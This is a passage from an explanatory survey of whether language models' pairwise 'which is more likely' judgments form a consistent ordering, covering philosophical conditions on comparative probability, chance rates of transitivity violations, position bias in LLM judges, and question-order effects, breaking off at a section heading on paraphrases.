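# Transitivity and order effects in language models' judgments of which claim is more likely

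## What makes a set of "more likely" answers an ordering?

Comparative confidence means being more confident in one claim than in another, whether or not either has a numerical probability. A commuter can be surer that it will rain tomorrow than that her train will run late, without having a percentage in mind for either. A researcher can show a large language model two claims and ask which is more likely, or show it two of its own answers and ask which it is surer of. A question that asks which of two items has more of some property is a pairwise comparison. If it permits no tie and no abstention, it is a forced choice.

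Researchers use comparisons partly because the confidence scores that models give are crude. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same score, 0.9, on half of the questions across 12 datasets, so the scores do little to separate its good answers from its bad ones. A ranking might do this better, but pairwise answers form a ranking only if they are consistent with one another. If a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A, no ranking of the three matches all of its answers.

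### Comparisons before numbers

Philosophers call a numerical degree of confidence a credence. Some philosophers think comparisons are more basic than credences. Comparativism, as Elliott describes it, is the view that comparative confidence is strictly more fundamental than absolute confidence, so that a number indicates where a claim stands in a ranking. The opposite view seems natural, that the commuter is surer of rain than of a late train because they are 70% sure of rain and 20% sure of a late train. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) quotes Koopman, who in 1940 called comparisons "the primordial intuition of probability" and numbers a construction on top of them.

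Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, collects the usual reasons. One is that people can lack any opinion about which of two claims is more likely. For example, many people are neither more confident in one of these claims nor equally confident in both: that copper will cost more than £2 a pound in some future year, and that nickel will cost more than £3. Nobody with a precise credence in each claim can be in that position, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Other philosophers add that thin evidence *ought* to leave such gaps, because exact credences would imply information that nobody has. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide* takes from Suppes the argument that comparative judgments are a sounder basis than explicit numbers for measuring what someone believes. Stefánsson (2016) defends the strong position that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical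 ones are not.

A remark like "I am twice as confident in A as in B" is an obvious problem for comparativists because it seems to need numbers. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some comparativists can make sense of it. A natural way to do this is to split A into two incompatible claims, each exactly as likely as B.

It is not clear how much of this carries over to language models. The argument from psychology does not, at least not directly, because a system that computes probabilities at every step does not lack numbers. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judge it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. The argument from measurement does carry over, as a hypothesis that comparisons may be steadier than numbers, which experiments can test.

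### The conditions on an ordering

Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of claims. For rain and a late train, the commuter must either say which is more likely or judge them equally likely. Transitivity requires, for example, that if she judges rain more likely than a late train, and a late train more likely than a power cut, she also judges rain more likely than a power cut.

Under the conjunction rule, "rain and a late train" cannot be more likely than "a late train", because every day with both is a day with a late train. Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Additivity requires that the order of two claims stay the same when each is joined by "or" to a third claim incompatible with both. In Konek's example, a car is behind one of three doors on a game show. Anyone more confident in door 1 than in door 2 must also be more confident in "door 1 or door 3" than in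 "door 2 or door 3".

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti listed completeness, transitivity and additivity as conditions, along with two that hardly anyone disputes: a certain truth is more likely than a contradiction, and nothing is less likely than a contradiction. The conjunction rule follows from these conditions. For example, "a late train without rain" is at least as likely as a contradiction. By additivity, adding "a late train with rain" to both sides preserves the order, so "a late train" is at least as likely as "a late train with rain".

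De Finetti conjectured that any ordering of finitely many claims that met his conditions would match some probability function, meaning that one could assign probabilities whose sizes reproduced every comparison. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959. Their counterexample has five basic possibilities; think of five runners, a to e, exactly one of whom will win. The ordering ranks all 32 claims that one can build from them ("a or c wins", and so on), and it includes these three comparisons:

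- "d" is likelier than "a or c"
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d"
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d"

If probabilities matched these three comparisons, adding the inequalities would give p(a) + p(b) + p(c) + p(d) + p(e) > 2p(a) + 2p(c) + 2p(d). Subtracting p(a) + p(c) + p(d) from both sides leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), so "b or e" would have to be more likely than "a, c or d". De Finetti's conditions, however, do not require this ranking to follow from the other three, so an ordering can satisfy them and still rank "a, c or d" as more likely. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's ordering does this, so no probabilities fit it even though it is complete, transitive and additive.

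Dana Scott supplied a condition in 1964 that closes this gap, and Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, gives it a concrete meaning. Someone receives a list of pairs of claims and picks one from each pair, trying to get as many true picks as possible. In the runners example, the picks are "d", "b or c", "a or e" and "a, c or d". Two picks and two rejects are true if a, c or d wins the race, and one of each is true if b or e wins. The picks therefore can't do better than the rejects, even though the person judged each pick more likely than the claim it was paired with.

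Snow argues that an instruction to rank claims by their credibility is too vague to require additivity. A person could judge an "or" claim by its most likely member alone. If door 1 is the most likely, "door 1 or door 2" and "door 1 or door 3" would then tie, even if door 2 is more likely than door 3. This ranking is transitive and never breaks the conjunction rule, but it is not a ranking by probability. So when a model is asked only "which is more likely?", additivity depends on a reading of the question that the prompt may not specify. A goal such as "pick the claims so that most of them come true" would specify it.

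If the claims in an experiment are logically unrelated, any complete and transitive ranking of them matches some assignment of probabilities, so transitivity is the only condition to test. Testing the other conditions requires claims built from one another.

### Gaps, ties and forced choices

Completeness is the condition that philosophers most often give up. Many people find Konek's copper and nickel claims incomparable, which is different from finding them equally likely. If the copper threshold drops from £2 to £1.99, the copper claim becomes slightly more likely. Someone who considered the two claims equally likely should then favour copper, but someone with no opinion will probably still have none.

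A forced choice cannot register the difference, because it produces an answer for every pair. Completeness therefore holds by construction, and the answers may form a ranking even if the model had none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the format matters in *Mind the Gap*, though for values and not for likelihood. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and in one version let the models reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". In that version, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's replies were neutral. For a model that gave only neutral replies, a forced-choice ranking would consist entirely of choices the model does not make when it has another option.

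Models may answer "Depends" because developers train them to hedge on questions of value, even when they lean consistently one way. Another result from the same paper counts somewhat against this explanation. The researchers also forced the models to choose between actions in concrete dilemmas and ranked the values by those choices. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral replies in the abstract comparisons and then dropping them raised the rank correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. So the comparisons on which that model would have stayed neutral if allowed were mostly adding noise. When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices remained.

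Models also misjudge whether someone else's stated preferences rank two options. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a person's preferences over items and asked about pairs of bundles that those preferences left unranked. All four models tested ranked almost every such pair lexicographically, using only the most important difference between the bundles. On a simpler task with single items, two of the models, including GPT-5.2, made the opposite error and called items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. These tasks test reasoning about a description rather than the model's own confidence, but the errors are a reason not to accept either a model's ranking or its "cannot compare" without checking.

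*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that letting models declare ties when judging which of two texts was better made violations of transitivity more likely. Allowing ties also strengthened the models' position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt.

### Reading a choice off a model

The cheapest method takes one reply per pair. It works with any model, but a firm verdict and a near coin-flip look the same.

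Repeated sampling gives a rate instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show a model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". They ask the question in both orders and count the replies to estimate the probability of choosing each outcome. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, sample every pair in both orders and four wordings, with random labels on the options. But when replies from both orders are pooled, a model that always picks the first option gets a rate of exactly 0.5 for every pair, just as a truly indifferent model would.

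The third method reads the model's probability for each answer instead of sampling answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), and some developers expose these numbers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) label two situations 1 and 2, ask which is morally worse, and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". The method can't be used on models whose developers keep token probabilities private, such as Claude. Researchers must also switch reasoning off, because they read the choice before the model has written anything, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

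Keeling and Street raise two objections to inferring confidence from samples or token probabilities. The first concerns temperature, a setting that the user picks and that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. For a choice between two tokens with raw scores x and y, and temperature T,

p(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − y)/T)).

If a model scores one option 1 higher than another, it picks that option with probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2, so it is unclear which number is the model's confidence. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary. Comparisons are less affected, because no temperature above zero changes which option is ahead or which of two pairs has the larger gap, so the order of these probabilities stays the same even when their size means little.

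Their other, deeper objection is that token probabilities belong to strings of text rather than to propositions, as credences do. A model can affirm a claim with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and its probabilities shift when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning. *Are language models rational?* (2024) also stresses that these probabilities concern the next token and not strength of belief, although it finds it natural to expect the two to go together. Numbered labels address the problem of synonyms, because the tokens "1" and "2" took at least 98% of the probability on average in every model in Wasson and colleagues' data, but they don't address rephrasing. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that token probabilities can also disagree with the probabilities that a model states in words, so there is no single number for a comparison to reflect.

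### Transitivity when choices vary

When choices are measured as rates, transitivity needs a new definition, and two are common. Both apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of the other two.

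| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | holds | holds |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | holds | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails |

The weak condition requires only that the majority verdicts form a consistent order. The strong condition comes from treating each item as a point on a scale. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A's lead over C is at least as large as either of the other two leads, so A should beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C. As Chawla and colleagues note, the strong condition holds in every model that gives each item a single score and adds independent noise of the same kind. This includes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores. The middle row of the table therefore gives a consistent ranking, but no set of such scores can reproduce its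 win rates.

### How many cycles would chance produce?

A cycle rate means little without a baseline. Three items make three comparisons and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers. Six of these patterns correspond to the six ways of ranking three items, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that chose each answer by coin flip would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples, so a cycle rate of 5% should be compared with 25%, not 100%.

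A whole set is much less likely than a single triple to be free of cycles by chance. Five items make ten comparisons and 1,024 possible patterns of answers, of which 120 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 11.7%, are free of cycles. For the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues compare, the share is 5,040 out of 2,097,152, or about a quarter of one percent. So a study that finds cycles in 3% of triples and one that finds them in half of its sets can be describing much the same behaviour.

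Allowing ties changes how often random replies break transitivity. With three possible replies per pair, there are 27 patterns for three items, and only 13 of them are consistent rankings with ties, so random replies break transitivity 52% of the time. If a study counts patterns such as "A level with B, B level with C, A above C" as violations, some of the extra violations it finds with a tie option may come from this change in the chance rate.

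A model that knows nothing about the claims can also answer by a fixed rule instead of at random. If it always picks the first option, and the researcher always shows A before B, A before C and B before C, its answers will form a perfect ordering. A model that always chose the more famous item, or the longer sentence, would be just as transitive. Cycles count against an ordering of confidence, but their absence shows only that the model ranked the items by some criterion, which may not be confidence.

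### Four different questions

Experimenters put quite different questions to models under the heading of comparison, and the answers bear on confidence to different degrees.

The direct question is "Which of these claims is more likely?" All the conditions above apply to it, and answers that follow a single probability function can never form a cycle. Its weakness is the vagueness that Snow describes. A model may read "likely" as "plausible" or "typical", so a violation may reflect that reading rather than the model's confidence.

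Shrivastava and colleagues use a second kind of comparison. They show a model two questions with its own answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" This also measures comparative confidence, but only in claims of the form "my answer to this question is right". The questions seldom have any logical connection, so transitivity is almost the only consistency condition that the replies can test. The replies can also show whether the answers the model ranks higher are more often correct, which the first kind often cannot. Judging a question's difficulty is similar to judging one's answer to it, but not the same, and the ranking became less useful when the researchers hid the answers and asked GPT-4o which question was harder. Accuracy, averaged over every possible cut-off for discarding the lowest-ranked answers, fell from 87.2% to 81.9%.

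Questions about quantities, such as "Which city has the greater population?" or "Which isotope has the longer half-life?" (both from Chawla and colleagues), have right answers that are easy to look up, but they rank cities and isotopes, not claims. Konek treats such judgments separately, as comparative estimates. For example, a travel agent may expect more customers for Hawaii than for Acapulco without a figure for either. If a model picks the Nile over the Danube as the longer river 90% of the time, that could at most indicate how sure it is of one claim, that the Nile is longer. It may not indicate even that, because Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* that models' choices often contradicted the numbers they gave for the same items, and tended to favour whichever item was more popular or in a preferred position.

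Even a reasoner with coherent probabilities can produce cycles in quantity questions, which is another reason to interpret them with care. Suppose someone gives probability one third to each of three orders for the lengths of rivers X, Y and Z, longest first: X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Then X is longer than Y, Y is longer than Z, and Z is longer than X, each with probability two thirds. Picking the more likely answer each time therefore yields a cycle, whereas comparing a single best estimate of each river's length never would.

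The last kind of question is which of two texts is better, which researchers often put to models when using them to judge other models' output. It has the least to do with confidence. "Better" can mean more accurate, clearer or more complete, and a judge that weighs these differently from pair to pair can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever it believes. Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles they found partly to position bias and partly to hidden criteria like these. Questions about which joke is funnier, which outcome is preferable or which act is morally worse also belong here. A stable order in the replies would be an order of taste or value, and a model could have one without being able to rank two claims by likelihood.

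## Does the answer change when the claims are put in a different order?

The order in which a prompt lists two events does not affect which is more likely. In a swap test, a researcher asks a model to compare the same two events twice, reversing their order the second time. If the model is comparing rain with a late train and picks whichever comes first, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the researcher can tell this without knowing which event is more likely. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes.

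Most of the swap tests discussed below were run on LLM judges, which are language models that decide which of two texts is better. The flip rates from these tests do not apply directly to questions about likelihood. But the arithmetic of position bias is the same for any question, and Lehmann and colleagues found that order was the strongest surface cue in factual comparisons too.

### How a swap separates lean from bias

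Suppose a model leans towards A by an amount d, and towards whatever comes first by an amount b. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p, which is zero when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The log-odds of choosing A are then

- d + b when A comes first
- d − b when A comes second

If the model's lean toward A is d = 0.5 and its bias toward the first claim is b = 1, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.5 when A comes first, and the model chooses A 82% of the time. When A comes second, the log-odds are −0.5 and it chooses A 38% of the time. Someone who saw only the first prompt would overestimate the preference for A, and someone who saw only the second would get its direction wrong. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the bias and recovers the lean: (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. Half their difference gives the bias, (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. Without the bias, this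 model would choose A 62% of the time.

*DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting LLM judges, traces this idea to Davidson and Beaver, who added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and proves that both orders are needed to separate the lean d from the bias b. A single order gives only their sum, d + b, so a lean of 1.5 with no bias would produce the same 82%.

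Recovering the lean is harder in practice than in theory. If the bias b is 5 and the lean d is 0.5, the model chooses A 99.6% of the time when A is first and 1.1% of the time when it is second. A researcher who samples ten replies in each order will most likely see the model choose A all ten times when it is first and never when it is second. The same result is also the most likely one if the lean is −0.5. Exact token probabilities would solve this, but not every developer exposes them. The alternative is to pool many pairs and estimate one bias for the whole judge, as Zhang and colleagues do. That assumes the bias is the same for every pair, but *DIAL* cites evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

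### Why close pairs flip, and what to do with them

If a model always gives its more probable answer, swapping the claims changes its verdict exactly when its bias toward one position is larger than its lean toward one claim. A bias of 1 changes the verdict when the lean is 0.5, but not when it is 2. The rate of changed verdicts therefore depends on the choice of pairs as much as on the model, and a researcher who tests only pairs where the model leans strongly toward one claim will find little bias in almost any model.

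Sampled replies also flip by chance. With d = 0.5 and no bias, two replies to the same question differ 47% of the time. A flip rate from sampled replies therefore needs to be compared with the rate for repeats in the *same* order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

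Many researchers run both orders and average the two rates. The average always falls on the correct side of 50%, but it understates the lean, and does so more as the bias grows:

| Lean d | Bias b | Rate for A when first | Rate for A when second | Average | Rate without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
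| 0.5 | 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 62% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 88% |

If the bias is the same for every pair, the averages still put the pairs in the right order, from closest to most lopsided, but they may not if the bias varies. A pair with a lean of 0.5 and a bias of 3 averages 52%, so it looks closer than a pair with a lean of only 0.2 and no bias, which averages 55%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the rates avoids this problem.

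Another common policy is to treat every flip as a tie, which discards more. In the bottom row of the table, this policy would record a tie on a pair for which an unbiased judge would choose A 88% of the time. The policy can also make a consistent judge look inconsistent. Suppose A is ahead of B by 0.7, B is ahead of C by 0.7, A is ahead of C by 1.4, and the bias is 1. The verdicts on A–B and B–C flip and become ties, while A beats C in both orders. Some studies count this pattern as a violation of transitivity, even though the leans in this example fit a single scale exactly.

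Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much this policy lowers accuracy. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B compare pairs of responses in both orders, with a tie as a third option, and scored it against the known better response. A correct verdict earned one point and a tie half a point. When they chose a verdict in each order and then combined the two, accuracy on the RewardBench test set was 56.7%. When they averaged the probabilities from the two orders before choosing the most likely verdict, it was 73.1%. The two methods differ only when the orders disagree, so the gain came from those pairs.

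Always naming a winner raised the squared error of the verdicts from 0.240 to 0.265, because the judge now chose a side even on pairs where the evidence was weak. Keeping the averaged probabilities instead of converting them to verdicts lowered the error to 0.222 at about the same accuracy. This suggests that when a verdict flips with the order of the claims, the two answers still hold some information about which claim the model favors, but that the difference in confidence is probably small.

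### How position bias creates and hides cycles

If a judge always picks the first option, its verdicts depend only on the order in which the claims are shown. When the claim listed earlier is always shown first, the verdicts form a perfectly transitive ranking. Averaging over both orders produces a tie on every pair. When each pair is shown once in random order, each verdict is random, and on average 25% of triples are cycles.

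A judge that has both real leans and a bias towards the option listed first can also produce cycles. Suppose a judge always gives its more probable answer, and leans by 0.5 towards A over B, by 0.5 towards B over C and by 1 towards A over C, which fits a single scale. If the bias is 1.5 and the prompts list A before B, B before C and C before A, the first option wins each time and the verdicts form a cycle.

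A bias can also hide a cycle. Suppose the judge leans by 0.5 towards A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no ranking fits its leans. Suppose it also has a bias of 1 towards the first claim in each pair, and every pair is shown in alphabetical order. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C because the bias outweighs the lean towards C. These judgments fit the ranking A, B, C, but only because of the order in which the claims were presented.

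For a judge whose leans do come from a single scale, one can work out when a random layout will produce cycles. Call the items A, B and C, from highest to lowest:

- If the bias is larger than the gap between A and C, position decides all three verdicts. Two of the eight possible layouts then give a cycle, or 25%.
- If the bias is larger than the A–B gap and the B–C gap but smaller than the A–C gap, A always beats C. A cycle then requires the prompts to list B before A and C before B, which happens in one layout out of four, again 25%.
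- If either the A–B gap or the B–C gap is larger than the bias, no layout gives a cycle.

Position bias produces cycles only among closely matched items, where they are as frequent as they would be if each choice were a coin flip. If a study shows each pair once, in random order, its results can't be used to distinguish these cycles from real ones. Keeping only the pairs on which both orders agree removes these cycles, but it also removes the close pairs, so a low cycle rate among the remaining pairs is weak evidence about the removed ones.

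### How strong the bias is

Two 2023 papers, one by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues and the other by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, identified position bias in LLM judges, according to *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng's paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that many later studies of judges have used. Li and colleagues showed six models pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions, with each pair in both orders. Asked directly which answer was better, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 93% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 78% and Anthropic's Claude 2 on 28%. Replies chosen at random from "first", "second" and "tie" would have matched on a third of pairs, so Claude 2's verdicts must have depended heavily on position. GPT-3.5's consistency fell to 39% when it had to score both answers instead of naming the better one.

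To reduce order effects, Li and colleagues split both answers into segments and interleaved them, which raised Claude 2's consistency to 83% and GPT-4's to 97%. Some of that gain may come from retrying, since their system splits the answers a different way whenever the verdicts still disagree. The method is also little help in comparing claims, because a single sentence is too short to split.

Order affects some recent judges much more than others. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on MT-Bench in the spring of 2026 and measured how far the rate at which each chose the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. The last two were also among the most repeatable judges, with test-retest reliability above 0.95. Repeating a question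 in the same order cannot reveal the problem, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same result every time.

A judge with a small gap on this measure can still flip often. If it picks the first slot in both orders on some pairs and the second slot in both orders on equally many others, it picks the first slot exactly 50% of the time, however many verdicts flip. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which judged summaries in a study described below, comes close to this. In one layout it chose the first slot both times on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot both times on 12.3%. It therefore chose the first slot 49.5% of the time, about as balanced as the best judges in Norman and colleagues' test, although nearly a quarter of its verdicts flipped.

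Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias for three judges that compared summaries from the SummEval dataset and could reply A, B or tie. Converted to b, the estimates are about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a minus sign means favouring the second summary. On an evenly matched pair, leaving ties aside, these judges would choose the second summary 55%, 76% and 99% of the time. In the raw counts, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of these pairs and whichever came first on only one.

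The size of a model's position bias can vary between tests. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a gap of only 4.1 points for the same Claude Haiku 4.5. The direction can change as well. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in Zhang and colleagues' data, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. Totals can also hide bias on individual questions. In the same paper, GPT-4.1-mini looked fairly balanced overall, mostly favouring the first response on 17 of 29 questions, yet both it and GPT-4o-mini had a statistically significant position bias on 24 of the 29.

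Asking a model to score each text separately avoids comparing two texts in one prompt, but some models still choose partly by an option's position in a list, even when the options are scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models grade one text at a time against a list of score descriptions, and shuffled the list. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first description too often, while Gemma 3 27B chose the last too often.

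### A close look at summary judging

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that layout drives the bias. Four models each summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges then compared the summaries two at a time for overall quality, in both orders and with no ties allowed, which gave 1,200 swap pairs per judge. The longer summary initially won 74% of the comparisons, so the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57%.

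They also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. The flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%:

| Judge | Article first | Summaries first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after them. The effect was most striking in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the article at the start, it chose the first slot in both orders on 52.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. With the article at the end, it mostly favoured the second slot. Moving the same article thus reversed the sign of b in the formula above. A prompt about the likelihood of two claims may contain no article, but it often contains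 background facts or evidence, and a researcher would have to test whether their placement has a similar effect.

One result seems to contradict the idea that judgments flip most often on close pairs. On a standard measure of textual similarity, where 1 is the maximum, pairs whose judgments flipped averaged 0.876 and the others averaged 0.868, a negligible difference. But nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of one another, so the study contained few clearly unequal pairs. Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar quality, since two summaries can differ in a single important fact. Zarei and colleagues conclude that judges rely on position when they must choose and can detect little difference in quality. A broader study of judges by Shi and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that the quality gap strongly influences position bias.

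Letting the judge call the summaries equal, with no other change, increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings. Disagreements here include pairs that the judge called equal in only one order. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but the model called another 26.4% equal in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet with the article first its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so offering the option changed its other choices. This fits Xu, Ruis and colleagues' earlier finding that allowing ties strengthened position bias.

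The option to say "equal" worked better when the judge compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as coherence or informativeness, and first wrote an analysis of each summary. When judging by criterion, adding both the "equal" option and the written analysis reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%, which is too few to rank all the summaries.

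Forcing a choice also hides how often the judge sees no difference between the claims, as Zhang and colleagues prove. If 60% of forced replies favour A, the judge may have a mild preference every time, or it may see no difference nine times out of ten and have a preference on the tenth. The forced replies are the same in both cases, so swapping the order of the claims cannot distinguish them, however often it is repeated.

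Zarei and colleagues also looked for cycles among triples of summaries, counting only those where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Of the 800 triples in each setting, only 117 to 365 qualified. At most 1.7% of the qualifying triples in any setting were cycles, and four of the eight settings had none. Random choices would have produced cycles in 25% of qualifying triples, far more than the judge did. However, requiring the same winner in both orders limited the test to a minority of triples that were easy to decide. The smallest group had no cycles among its 117 triples, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

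### When the bias is small

Some judges rarely change their verdicts when the order is swapped. For *PARIKSHA*, an evaluation of 30 models in ten Indian languages, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the responses swapped. GPT-4 and the human raters each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time on average, with ties allowed. Li and colleagues similarly found 93% for GPT-4, and Norman and colleagues found only tiny gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

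The choice of pairs probably contributed to the result in *PARIKSHA*. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small models with little training in Indian languages, so many pairs must have had a clear winner, and reversing the order rarely changes the verdict on such pairs. GPT-4 also called fewer ties than the human raters. When both responses contained made-up facts, it chose a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for the humans. So a judge can be almost unaffected by order and still choose a winner where people would call a tie.

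### When one question follows another

Order can also matter between questions, if an earlier answer affects a later one. Surveys of people show this clearly. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, recounts a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first. These are the shares who said yes:

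| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when each man came first and by 3 points when each came second. A pollster's estimate of how much more people trusted Gore would therefore depend heavily on question order.

Despite this shift, the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions, trusting one man but not the other, was nearly the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225). The QQ equality is the claim that these two shares are equal. QQ is short for "quantum question", because Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. The equality holds closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys. Probability theory does not require it, since the two orders involve different groups of people.

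The equality does not show that minds are quantum systems, because ordinary mechanisms can produce it too. Kang gives one in which people repeat their first answer with some fixed probability r and otherwise answer the second question afresh. If p and q are the two shares of "yes" when each question comes first, the share of people with different answers is

(1 − r) × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

whichever question comes first. With p = 0.50, q = 0.68 and r = 0.55, the formula gives 0.225. The same r predicts 60% for Clinton and 58% for Gore in second place, close to the actual 57% and 60%. But this mechanism also predicts that order effects will be larger when the two first-place ratings are further apart, and Kang reports that the human data show almost no such relation, with a correlation of only 0.04.

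In July 2026 Kang tried the test on a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. Kang asked one question and read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers, then entered each answer into the conversation and read the probabilities for the other question. Kang repeated this with the questions reversed and calculated the share of disagreeing answers for each order. The two shares differed by more than Kang's limit of 0.02 on 13 of the 18 pairs.

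Kang argues that this apparent difference between the model and people does not show that they really differ. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer at most of the points where Kang measured it. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent barely helped, since its answers remained just as extreme for seven of the eight pairs Kang tested this way.

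When answers are this close to certain, the equality means little. In a survey, the share of disagreeing answers can take any value, so a match between 0.221 and 0.225 is informative. When every answer is almost fixed, the share is close to 0 or 1 in each order. The two shares match if neither answer changes with the order, and they differ by almost 1 if one answer changes. If both answers change, the shares match again despite a large order effect. One of Kang's pairs is close to this last case. In one order the model always answered no to both questions, and in the other it answered yes to both with probability 0.39. The two answers never disagreed in either order, so the equality held perfectly even though both "yes" rates differed by 39 percentage points between the orders.

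The answer labels also affected the results. Thirteen pairs labeled the answer options A and B, and Kang measured each pair under both assignments of letters. On four of them, swapping the letters changed the result between "equality holds" and "equality fails". On another, the difference between the shares was −0.56 under one assignment and +0.92 under the other. The average of +0.18 looks like a moderate effect, but neither assignment produced one. The pilot covers one small model, and some of the model's near-certain answers may reflect firm opinions, though a firm opinion should not depend on which option is labeled A.

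Near-certain probabilities also make the result of the swap test less reliable. A lean can still be calculated, because log-odds distinguish 99% from 99.99%. A model that chooses A with probability 99.99% when A comes first and 0.1% when A comes second has log-odds of 9.2 and −6.9, which gives a lean of 1.15 towards A and a bias of about 8. But that lean is small compared with the two log-odds it is calculated from, so a modest change in either of them, such as one caused by a different label, could reverse its sign.

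## Does the answer change when the question is reworded or reversed?

A researcher can also keep the two claims in the same order and change the question. They might paraphrase "Which is more likely?" as "Which has the higher probability?" or translate it into French. A model with a stable ranking of the claims should pick the same one each time. If the researcher instead asks "Which is less likely?", the model should pick the other claim, which is called negation consistency.

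### Paraphrases

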